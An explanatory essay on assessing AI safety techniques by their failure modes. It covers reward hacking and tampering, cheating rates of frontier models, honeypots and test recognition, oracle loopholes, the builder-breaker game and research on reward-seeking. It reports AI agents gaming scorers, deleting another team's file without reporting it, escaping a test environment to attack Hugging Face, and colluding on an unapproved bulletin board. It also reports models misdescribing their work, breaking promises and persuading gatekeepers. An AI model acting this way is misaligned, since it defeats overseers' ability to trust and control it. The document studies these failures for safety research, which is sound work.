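# Assessing AI safety techniques by listing their failure modes: the case of reward-based methods

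## Reward, safety techniques and the idea of a failure mode

A safety technique is a change that developers make to an AI system, or to its training, to prevent harm. Older texts use the term "control method." Examples include cutting a system off from the internet and deducting points in training whenever the system breaks something. One way to judge a technique is to list the harm it prevents, the assumptions it relies on, and its failure modes. A failure mode is any condition that gives the technique a more than negligible chance of not preventing the harm, whether or not anyone has seen it happen.

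Engineers have kept lists of failure modes for machinery since the late 1940s. Applying them to AI takes some adjustment, mostly because training can push an AI system into something close to searching for ways around its safeguards, which ordinary machinery does not do. Many of the safety techniques researchers have proposed work through reward, so this section begins with the vocabulary of reward.

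### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets readings from its sensors at each step, takes an action (moving, sucking or emptying its bin) and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns readings into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The same terms apply to a language model that writes software. Its actions are the code and commands it produces, and its reward might be the share of tests the code passes.

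Reward arrives over many steps, so training has to weigh early reward against late. The standard way is to increase a discounted sum,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the future fades much faster.

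Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every patch of dust that a sensor at its intake registers, and it can clear one patch per step. Four possible policies would earn the following rewards.

| Policy | Reward at each step | Sum at γ = 0.9 | Sum at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the three patches, then stop | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 … | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| Suck up one patch, tip it out, repeat | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 … | 5.26 | 1.33 |
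| Jam the sensor so that it always registers dust | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean the three patches, then jam the sensor | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 … | 9.27 | 1.88 |

Cleaning first and jamming the sensor afterwards earns the most reward in both columns, and anyone who watched only the first three steps would see the robot clean perfectly. A heavier discount shrinks the gain from jamming but doesn't remove it. Training may not find this policy, because the robot has to jam the sensor at least once, by accident or by exploring, before there is any extra reward to reinforce. Once it has done so, jamming the sensor again earns more reward than not jamming it.

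### Reward hacking and reward tampering

The designers want a clean floor. The sensor's count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that aim. Designers use proxies because training requires a number. This proxy looked reasonable because the count and the cleanliness rise together when the robot cleans in the ordinary way.

Tipping the dust out and sucking it up again is reward hacking, which means scoring high reward in a way the designers did not intend. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses the term for reinforcement learning models that settle on unintended solutions which bring high reward. Jamming the sensor is reward tampering, a kind of reward hacking that changes how the reward is computed or the information used to compute it. The sensor still counts accurately when the robot recycles dust, but jamming it makes the count false. A better proxy, such as a camera that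 checks the floor, would stop the recycling, but it would not help against tampering if the robot could also reach the camera.

Both have real counterparts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of compiled files that several software teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It had freed the space, and the space was measured correctly, so by the narrowest measure the task was done.

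Examples closer to tampering come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw models reach impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. Exploiting a bug can count as either hacking or tampering. It is tampering if the agent rewrites the scorer or feeds it false data, and hacking if the agent leaves the scorer alone. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and could tell that users did not intend the behaviour, so ignorance does not seem to explain it.

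A larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

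### How often current models do it

The newest figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched on December 1, 2026. It measures reward hacking in 20 models as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

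Faisal reports that, among the other models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and the four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The highest scores were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test had only twenty-five scenarios, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models may be partly luck, but the gap between 4% and 50% is not. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

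The same models score quite differently on other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30% on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still building. On Gray Swan's scenarios, the rate was 4.1% for each. Some of the gap is probably because Goodhart Labs builds environments that offer a tempting shortcut.

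Models have also cheated at high rates on cybersecurity tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute ran five models 475 times each and counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that broke the rules or fell outside the task's scope. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security firm Dreadnode and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because the British rates are shares of all attempts and Dreadnode's is a share of successes. Cheating had a large effect on scores in the Dreadnode audit, where models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly 26.1% of the time.

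Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The sternest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tests by cheating, and cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is closer to tampering. For four models, a prompt against cheating increased it. An instruction is about the easiest safety technique to apply, and here it worked for most models on most tasks but still had failure modes.

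### Failure lists in engineering

The classic engineering method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which the US military formalised in 1949. An analyst goes through a machine part by part and lists the ways each part can fail. The analyst then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect would be, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm (10 means practically undetectable). The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

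The fuel valve of an industrial furnace can stick open, so that operators cannot cut off the fuel in an emergency. An analyst might rate this failure mode 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives a score of 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. The igniter sometimes fails to light the burner, which delays production. If the analyst rates this failure mode 4 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 4 for detection, its score is also 144. The two failure modes then get equal priority, even though only the first can kill people.

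The standard objection is that ranks are not quantities. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, but the ranks only show that it is worse. If the analyst had labelled deadly failures 10 instead of 9, the valve would score 160 and move ahead of the igniter, even though neither part had changed. The American and German car industries accepted this objection in their joint 2019 handbook, which replaced the product with a table of priorities that puts severity first. Practice in oil and gas seems to be similar. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains that companies may multiply probability by cost for financial risks, but usually sort safety risks into buckets of likelihood and consequence and then reduce the risks in the worst buckets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the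 essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

The occurrence rank is a further problem for reward-based techniques because it treats failures as chance events that happen at a steady rate. Hair may jam a dust sensor once in a thousand hours, and an analyst can look up that rate. But how often the robot itself jams the sensor depends on how much reward this brings and how long training lasts, so a failure that looks rare at the start of training can become routine by the end.

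### Failures without a broken part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem rather than starting from a system's parts. Someone or something issues commands, something else carries them out, and feedback comes back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI. It starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning system states that can lead to those losses. The next step is to model the control structure. For each control action, the analyst then asks when it would be unsafe and traces how that could happen.

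There are four ways for a control action to be unsafe. Consider a monitor that can halt an AI coding agent:

- The halt is missing. The agent starts deleting records and no command comes.
- The halt comes when nobody needs it, for instance halfway through moving a database, and leaves the data in pieces.
- The timing is off, and the command arrives after the agent's change has gone live.
- The duration is wrong. An operator lifts the halt before anyone has found the cause.

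Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that the monitor, the agent and the operator may all be working to specification in all of these cases. They applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Fault trees and similar tools trace an accident back to a part that failed, and FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components. In their view, such methods miss hazards that arise between components when none has failed.

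They found that code reviewers at such a company look at one change at a time. If nobody is responsible for the access policy as a whole, every change can pass review while the safeguards slowly loosen. Similarly, a monitor that reports within 30 minutes may work as designed and still be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. The public documents they used also name someone authorized to widen a model's deployment, but nobody authorized to narrow it.

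Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public documents, and that a controller missing from those may well exist inside a company. They also accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. This dependence on the analyst is a real weakness of the method, but FMEA has it too, since someone has to think of each failure before ranking it.

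I find no better illustration of their main point than the robot vacuum, whose recycling policy involves no defective part whatever.

The robot vacuum is a small example of their main point. When it recycles dust, its motor, sensor and training process all work as designed, so a list of failures for each part would miss the problem. The failure comes from combining a proxy with an agent trained to get high scores.

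### Hidden and evident failures

FMEA's detection rank only partly captures the distinction between evident failures, which are noticeable in normal operation, and hidden failures, which are not. A MIRI essay gives the example of tyres. A driver notices a flat tyre within moments, but a flat spare can sit in the boot for years until someone needs it. Refineries have the same problem with valves they rarely use. A valve that has stuck open causes no difficulty until a furnace malfunctions and the operators have to cut off its fuel. What would have been an expensive shutdown then becomes a deadly fire. Safety equipment is especially prone to hidden failures because it is idle most of the time. Evident failures can be terrible too, but they at least give people something to investigate and fix.

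Training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Developers test models with honeypots, staged situations in which a model could gain by misbehaving. If the model misbehaves, they learn something useful. Training the model until it passes, however, rewards whatever makes it pass, including skill at recognising or fooling the test. The essayist notes that people in the field call this "the Most Forbidden Technique".

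There is some evidence that current models respond to signs of a test. peralice added one line to the prompt of a single honeypot, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. It does not show that anyone trained the model against honeypots. But it does mean that a low cheating rate on a test can come from less cheating or from better recognition of tests, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which.

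Reading the transcripts does not always reveal cheating either. In the same work, peralice reviewed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected false alarms, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in that account did not match those in the code. The British tests found something similar on a larger scale. According to Constantin, when the models were asked about their behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

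### An early list for AI

AI safety researchers were listing the strengths and weaknesses of safety techniques well before they had cheating rates to report. Stuart Armstrong wrote *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* in the early 2010s at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre in Oxford. The paper concerns a hypothetical oracle, an AI far more intelligent than people that its builders confine and that only answers questions. Armstrong went through the methods of keeping an oracle safe one by one, in three groups: confinement, checks, and control of the system's motivation.

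Physical confinement is necessary but insufficient. Builders can put the machine in a sealed cage, give it no moving parts, and surround it with explosives. These measures block physical escape and their effects are well understood, but they don't protect against persuasion. Armstrong cites an informal experiment in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and talked three out of five human gatekeepers into letting him out. Five games between people are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they are enough to list persuasion of the gatekeeper as a failure mode. Restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would slow such an attack. The restriction becomes less effective as the number of questions grows, since each answer can carry part of a hidden message. Even truthful answers could steer people in a harmful direction.

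The checks all depend on what the oracle can work out. Testing a random sample of its answers gives a good estimate of its trustworthiness, as long as the testers choose the sample after the oracle has answered. If it can deduce which questions they will check, it may answer those differently. Several oracles that face the same question may find it hard to agree on a lie if they differ enough and cannot communicate. Honeypots are useful early in development, but Armstrong expected them to be nearly useless against a system clever enough to recognize them. His concern was about superintelligence, but Fable 5.2, which is some way short of that, already behaves differently when a prompt mentions a benchmark.

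Armstrong thought further work on motivation had the most to offer, but saw an awkward trade-off there. Explicit rules are secure if someone can define every term in them, but few people can. For example, a ban on leaving "the box" needs definitions of the box, leaving and the oracle itself, including any modified copies. A utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome, is comparatively easy to check but extremely hard to write. For an oracle that has one, Armstrong suggested a high discount rate to stop it from planning far ahead. The vacuum example did this by lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.5, which made jamming the sensor much less rewarding but still worth doing after the cleaning was finished.

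Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is easy to teach with but hard to check. Armstrong credited it with several advantages. A system can learn a complicated concept from human feedback without anyone defining it, and may even notice a pattern that its teachers missed. If it has understood the concept as they meant it, it will follow the spirit of a restriction and not just the letter. Learned concepts also hold up somewhat better than written rules when the system's understanding of the world changes, because they depend less on an exact definition.

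Most of the fears concern that "if". Nobody can be sure what the system has learned, and having its code does not help people who cannot understand it. The danger grows when training ends and the system takes on a new role, where a concept may no longer mean the same thing to it, or when it meets situations very different from those in its training.

The remaining fear is that training on human feedback gives a system practice in social engineering, the skill that confinement cannot guard against. The system learns which responses make reward more likely. Its teachers determine the reward more than anything else does, so a detailed model of them helps it get more reward. The teachers play the same role as the robot vacuum's sensor. The vacuum has to reach its sensor to jam it, but the system is in contact with its teachers every time it answers.

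## How to list a technique's strengths and loopholes

Armstrong's survey of oracles discussed each safety method separately, so it is hard to tell whether honeypots, for instance, have worse problems than confinement. Techniques are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each one. No single source lists the six questions below, which combine Armstrong's habit of asking what an objective really favours, STPA's search for unsafe control actions, and an exercise called builder and breaker.

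1. What does the technique claim to prevent? A useful answer names a harm, such as a robot jamming its own sensor. "Makes the system safer" is too vague for anyone to say when it has failed.
2. What must be true for the claim to hold? A harm, together with the assumptions under which the technique prevents it, makes up one strength.
3. What behaviour would score highest under the rule as written? The analyst sets aside what the designers meant and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. If that policy is harmful, it is a loophole: a failure mode that an agent reaches by doing well on the stated objective.
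4. Which assumption can the agent itself make false? A robot vacuum has no influence over how much dust blows in from the street, but it can reach its own sensor.
5. What evidence is there? A proof about an idealised agent, an experiment on a toy network and a test on a current model all count, though they support different claims.
6. What does each repair cost or break? Besides the safety cost, meaning the performance, money or time given up, a repair can open a new loophole.

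Researchers can get evidence about a technique by deliberately training a model to misbehave and testing whether the technique corrects it. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes testing alignment methods on as wide a range of such models as possible. When a model exploits a flaw in a training environment, developers fix the flaw and carry on. The agenda warns that repeating this is likely to remove the hacks that are easy to notice and leave the ones that are hard to catch.

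### The scoring oracle

Stuart Armstrong's scoring oracle makes a good first case because its whole rule fits on one line. Armstrong, in *AI safety*, a set of slides from the Future of Humanity Institute, described an oracle that outputs a number $M$, its estimate of some positive quantity $U$, such as a company's profit next year. Now and then a random device erases the answer before anyone can read it. Call that event $E$. The oracle's reward is

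$$R = (2MU - M^2)\, I_E$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle earns nothing for answers that people read.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design the counterfactual oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone sees its answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system calculates the reward once the true value of $U$ is known.

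The technique is meant to prevent manipulation through the content of answers. It works only if the oracle has no other way to affect the world, its answer doesn't change the chance of erasure, the automated scorer is out of the oracle's reach, and the oracle's only goal is its reward for the current question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. Once people have read a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would make 6 without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong, but publishing a forecast of 10.5 raises it to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so that forecast is correct. An oracle trained to make accurate published forecasts would therefore learn to forecast 10.5, which would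 raise the company's profit by 75%. A more capable oracle might find answers that change much more than a company's profit, including answers that lead people to release it.

To see what Armstrong's rule favours instead, write $p$ for the probability of erasure and $\mu$ for $E(U \mid E)$, the average value of $U$ when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't influence investors, so $\mu$ does not depend on $M$. The expected reward is

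$$p\,(2M\mu - M^2) = p\,\big[\mu^2 - (M-\mu)^2\big]$$

The term $(M-\mu)^2$ is never negative, so the oracle does best by making it zero, with $M = \mu = E(U \mid E)$. Scores that reward an honest average in this way are called proper scoring rules. Any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$ gives one, namely $g(M) + (U - M)\,g'(M)$. Armstrong's rule is the case $g(M) = M^2$.

The table applies the rule to the company that would make 6. The last column shows what the same score would be if the oracle also received it for answers that people read.

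| Forecast | Profit if unread | Score if unread | Profit if read | Score if read answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 7.8 | 57.6 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 15.75 | 10.5 | 110.25 |
| 20 | 6 | −160 | 16.2 | 248 |

If the oracle were rewarded for answers that people read, larger forecasts would always earn more. Under Armstrong's rule, the last column doesn't count. With an erasure probability of 1%, the expected reward is 0.36 for a forecast of 6, about 0.16 for 10.5 and −1.60 for 20. A self-fulfilling forecast earns less because the extra profit it creates appears only when the oracle gets no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram of two parallel worlds. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

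The experimental evidence is slim. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 such companies. It learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because each company's profit ended up 30% above the published forecast. This confirms that the formula does what the algebra predicts, but a network this small could not manipulate anyone, so the experiment can't show that the design restrains a manipulative system.

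### Loopholes in the scoring oracle

At the optimum, the expected reward is

$$P(E)\cdot E(U \mid E)^2$$

The derivation treated $P(E)$ as fixed, but an oracle that can influence the random device can increase its expected reward by making erasure more likely. For the company that would make 6, raising the chance of erasure from 1% to 50% raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 18. The oracle's forecasts would stay perfectly accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the problem.

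The direction of this incentive depends on the exact form of the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the negative squared error, $-(U-M)^2$, gives the same forecast as Armstrong's rule, because the two differ only by $U^2$, which an unread answer can't change. But the best expected reward is then $-P(E)$ times the variance of $U$, which is zero or less, while the reward for a read answer is still exactly zero. An oracle under this rule therefore gains by making erasure rarer. The two rules have opposite loopholes, so a designer who swapped one for the other to simplify the code would also change what the oracle has a reason to tamper with.

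Another loophole exists if the oracle values reward from later episodes. Suppose that reading a forecast of 20 instead of 6 would persuade people to raise the erasure rate from 1% to 50% for the next ten questions of the same kind. Announcing 20 would lower the oracle's expected reward on the current question by about 2 points. If people then read the answer, its expected reward on the later questions would rise by about 176 points. Shutting the oracle down after each question helps only if the trained system places no value on its successors' rewards, which the reward formula doesn't guarantee.

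An attacker could also target the automated scorer. An output of a single number gives an attacker very little to work with, but Armstrong and O'Rourke place no limit on how much the oracle may output, and a long text could contain something that exploits a bug in the scorer. That would be reward tampering, and it would happen exactly when no person is looking at the output.

The technique can also fail even if the agent does nothing to undermine it. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which they have read the second one's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. The ban would be hard to enforce against a rival company that runs its own oracle with its own random device.

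Even when everything works, the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this is the wrong world to describe, since anyone using the answer has read it. In the example, the oracle answers 6, which is correct for the world where nobody reads the forecast, but the company actually makes 7.8. This is an advantage for warnings, because people who ask about future risks want to know what will happen if they don't act. But such a forecast is a poor basis for deciding whether to invest in the company.

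### What the repairs cost

The obvious repair for the erasure loophole is to pay the oracle the same whether or not the device erases its answer. The correct payment for a read answer would be $\mu^2$, but the designers don't know $\mu$, which is why they asked. Suppose they use the oracle's own estimate and pay $M^2$ for read answers. With a 1% chance of erasure and $\mu = 6$, the expected reward becomes

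$$0.01\,(12M - M^2) + 0.99\,M^2 = 0.12M + 0.98M^2$$

This grows without limit, so the oracle's best answer is now the largest number it can print. The repair replaces a loophole that required influence over a random device with one that requires only printing a large number. Armstrong's indifference formula for off-switches uses compensation more carefully.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a different fix, in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so there is no real erasure for it to bring about. The drawback, presumably, is that nobody can check the forecasts against real cases in which an answer went unread, so the forecasts' quality depends on the model.

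Real erasures also have a drawback, because whoever asked the question gets no answer and someone still has to find out the true value. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even after an erasure, or the oracle learns nothing useful. As Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the erased questions are the training data. At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes a hundred questions to get one training example. Data is even scarcer for questions about plans. Armstrong suggests a version that rewards the oracle only if some condition $X$ also holds, such as the company opening a second factory, so that the best answer is $E(U \mid E, X)$. If $X$ holds one time in ten, independently of erasure, it takes a thousand questions to get one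 example.

Heitzig would rather have the oracle forecast what happens after people read its answer, but there may be several forecasts that would come true. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If the oracle announces 0.1, investors stay away and 0.1 becomes correct. Announcing 0.9 attracts investors and makes 0.9 correct, and 0.8 would also come true, though precariously. An oracle that picks one of these is deciding her future. Heitzig therefore has the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the forecast if nobody reads the answer to the value reached by repeatedly publishing a forecast and updating it for people's reactions. For the company in the earlier example, the forecasts rise from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and eventually 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

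A range is less useful than a single number, and it can leave out self-fulfilling forecasts. If the startup's chance would be 0.5 with no forecast, repeated forecasts would probably slide down to 0.1, and the range from 0.1 to 0.5 would not include the self-fulfilling 0.9. Heitzig offers a wider version that does include it. Both versions require the oracle to predict how people would react to every answer it might give, which it would also need to know to manipulate them.

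### Builder and breaker

Finding loopholes one at a time is slow, and the person who designed a technique may not be the best person to look for them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, organise the work as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. Their running example is an AI that guards a diamond.

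The AI operates a vault that holds a diamond and is full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which forecast looks best. Some forecasts look good only because the actions tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor must somehow encode this information, or it couldn't have forecast the picture. The aim is to train a "reporter" that answers questions about the information the predictor encodes.

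In the first round of the game, the builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hoping that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people understand the world in different terms. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce, a direct translator from the predictor's terms into human ones. The breaker replies that training might instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both reporters give the same answers on every training example, so they get the same score. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

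The builder can then argue that the scenario makes no sense, or try another strategy, such as having a person operate the vault and label the results, since operators know about their own tricks. The breaker answers with a reporter that applies human concepts as skilfully as possible. It would catch any trick that a person could devise but miss one based on physics that no human understands. The builder then adds AI assistants to extend human understanding, and the breaker points out that this might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues count that as a defeat, because they want a method that adds only a little to the computing power needed for training.

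The best counterexamples rule out a whole family of proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas, and one group of entries rewarded reporters for varying their answers, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look alike. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, all of these entries fail against a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers vary a great deal, so it earns the reward, but they are unrelated to the truth.

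To win, the breaker has to describe a model that understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong, but doesn't have to show that such a model is likely. Christiano and colleagues use this worst-case standard because a strategy that works on human-level AI might break soon afterwards, with little warning, and because they expect simple imagined cases to be quicker to work through than experiments. The standard is very demanding. When ARC announced the competition in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it had found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, though it acknowledged that such situations might never arise in practice.

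Abram Demski's essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, and the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan while the builder guards against rejecting a good one. The builder should state an argument's assumptions, keep them few and make each as plausible as possible, because every assumption is another way for the plan to fail. Demski suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before no argument for safety is left. For example, if three arguments each rely on a different pair of the same three assumptions, one argument still holds when any single assumption fails. He warns that accepting weak arguments can easily inflate this count.

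Demski also extends the game to claims about probability. If a builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the breaker can object that all ten might land tails. The chance is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if being wrong would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the chance is too small to matter, but a worst-case analysis would accept the objection in both cases.

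Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a claim that is probabilistic in this sense in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design is a successor to the oracle that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed body of data, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so there is no need to erase anything. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in training favours them. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers.

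Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hazards that the data don't reveal, and that the predictor could still become part of a system that pursues goals. They give requirements, but no finished method, for the step that separates facts from mere claims. A breaker would probably start with this step or with the assumption about rarity.

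### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Demski's main counterexample applies to nearly every technique that works through reward. Feedback that fits the lesson the designers want to teach also fits the lesson "get good feedback by whatever means." An agent that learns the second lesson may manipulate the people or machines that provide the feedback. Demski claims that reward alone can't rule this out, so a good plan needs some other reason to expect that it won't happen. This is not a prediction that trained agents will manipulate their feedback.

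Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are considering only a small and contorted set of the possible solutions. In his example, developers train a network on ordinary data and then reward it for approaching diamonds. He conjectured that early in training, the network has no detailed model of its own training process. If the first updates motivate it to seek diamonds, that motivation already earns the reward, so there is little pressure to develop an interest in the reward process itself.

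Turner accepted that this might be wrong, but he disliked the step from "this might fail" to "basic reinforcement learning won't work". He would rather run experiments to find out which training conditions cause the failure.

Demski replied that the game is a kind of search, and a search can return to options that looked bad earlier. Turner's argument about diamonds is the sort of answer a builder can give. If the breaker finds an assumption that experiments can test, the builder can test it next. Demski admitted that he was biased against such evidence, because he doubted that results from today's systems would carry over to far more capable ones. Turner then agreed that his complaint was more about how he had seen people practise the method than about the method itself.

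They still disagreed about large networks. Demski thought that a big enough network would contain, by chance, the beginnings of both motivations, so training would have to favour one over the other. Turner expected updates to strengthen simple features first, and any model of the training process to form only after other motivations were in place. Demski called this a crux. He would consider deceptive alignment (good behaviour in training that serves to protect different goals) basically solved if some measure of simplicity could reliably screen out models of the training process. As far as he knew, nobody had found such a measure.

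Turner's complaint does identify a weakness of failure lists, which is that a counterexample somebody imagined can look as serious as one researchers have measured. It helps to note next to each failure mode whether anyone has tested the assumption behind it and which training conditions would change the answer.

### Testing whether models track their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, tests the disputed assumption. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Citing Turner, it distinguishes this from scoring well out of habit.

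Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader rewards something else doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and act accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts.

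Changing one belief at a time gave ambiguous results. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts writing more of them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might assume that users like them too. So the documents gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies wrote comprehensions shows whose preference the model follows.

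The researchers mainly studied OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, at four points during its reinforcement learning and without any safety training. They trained 36 copies of the model from each point, covering three matters of coding style and all six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law), with each pair's preferences assigned both ways round. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on. Pairings without the grader changed less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

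They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model needs administrator rights to finish a programming task. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool, but the task requires that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
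|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The differences are more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early stage, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, gives a simple example of the behaviour. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The transcript was hand-picked, but on tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs. They mentioned the grader in their reasoning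 in only 30–32% of runs, so reading the reasoning would miss some cases.

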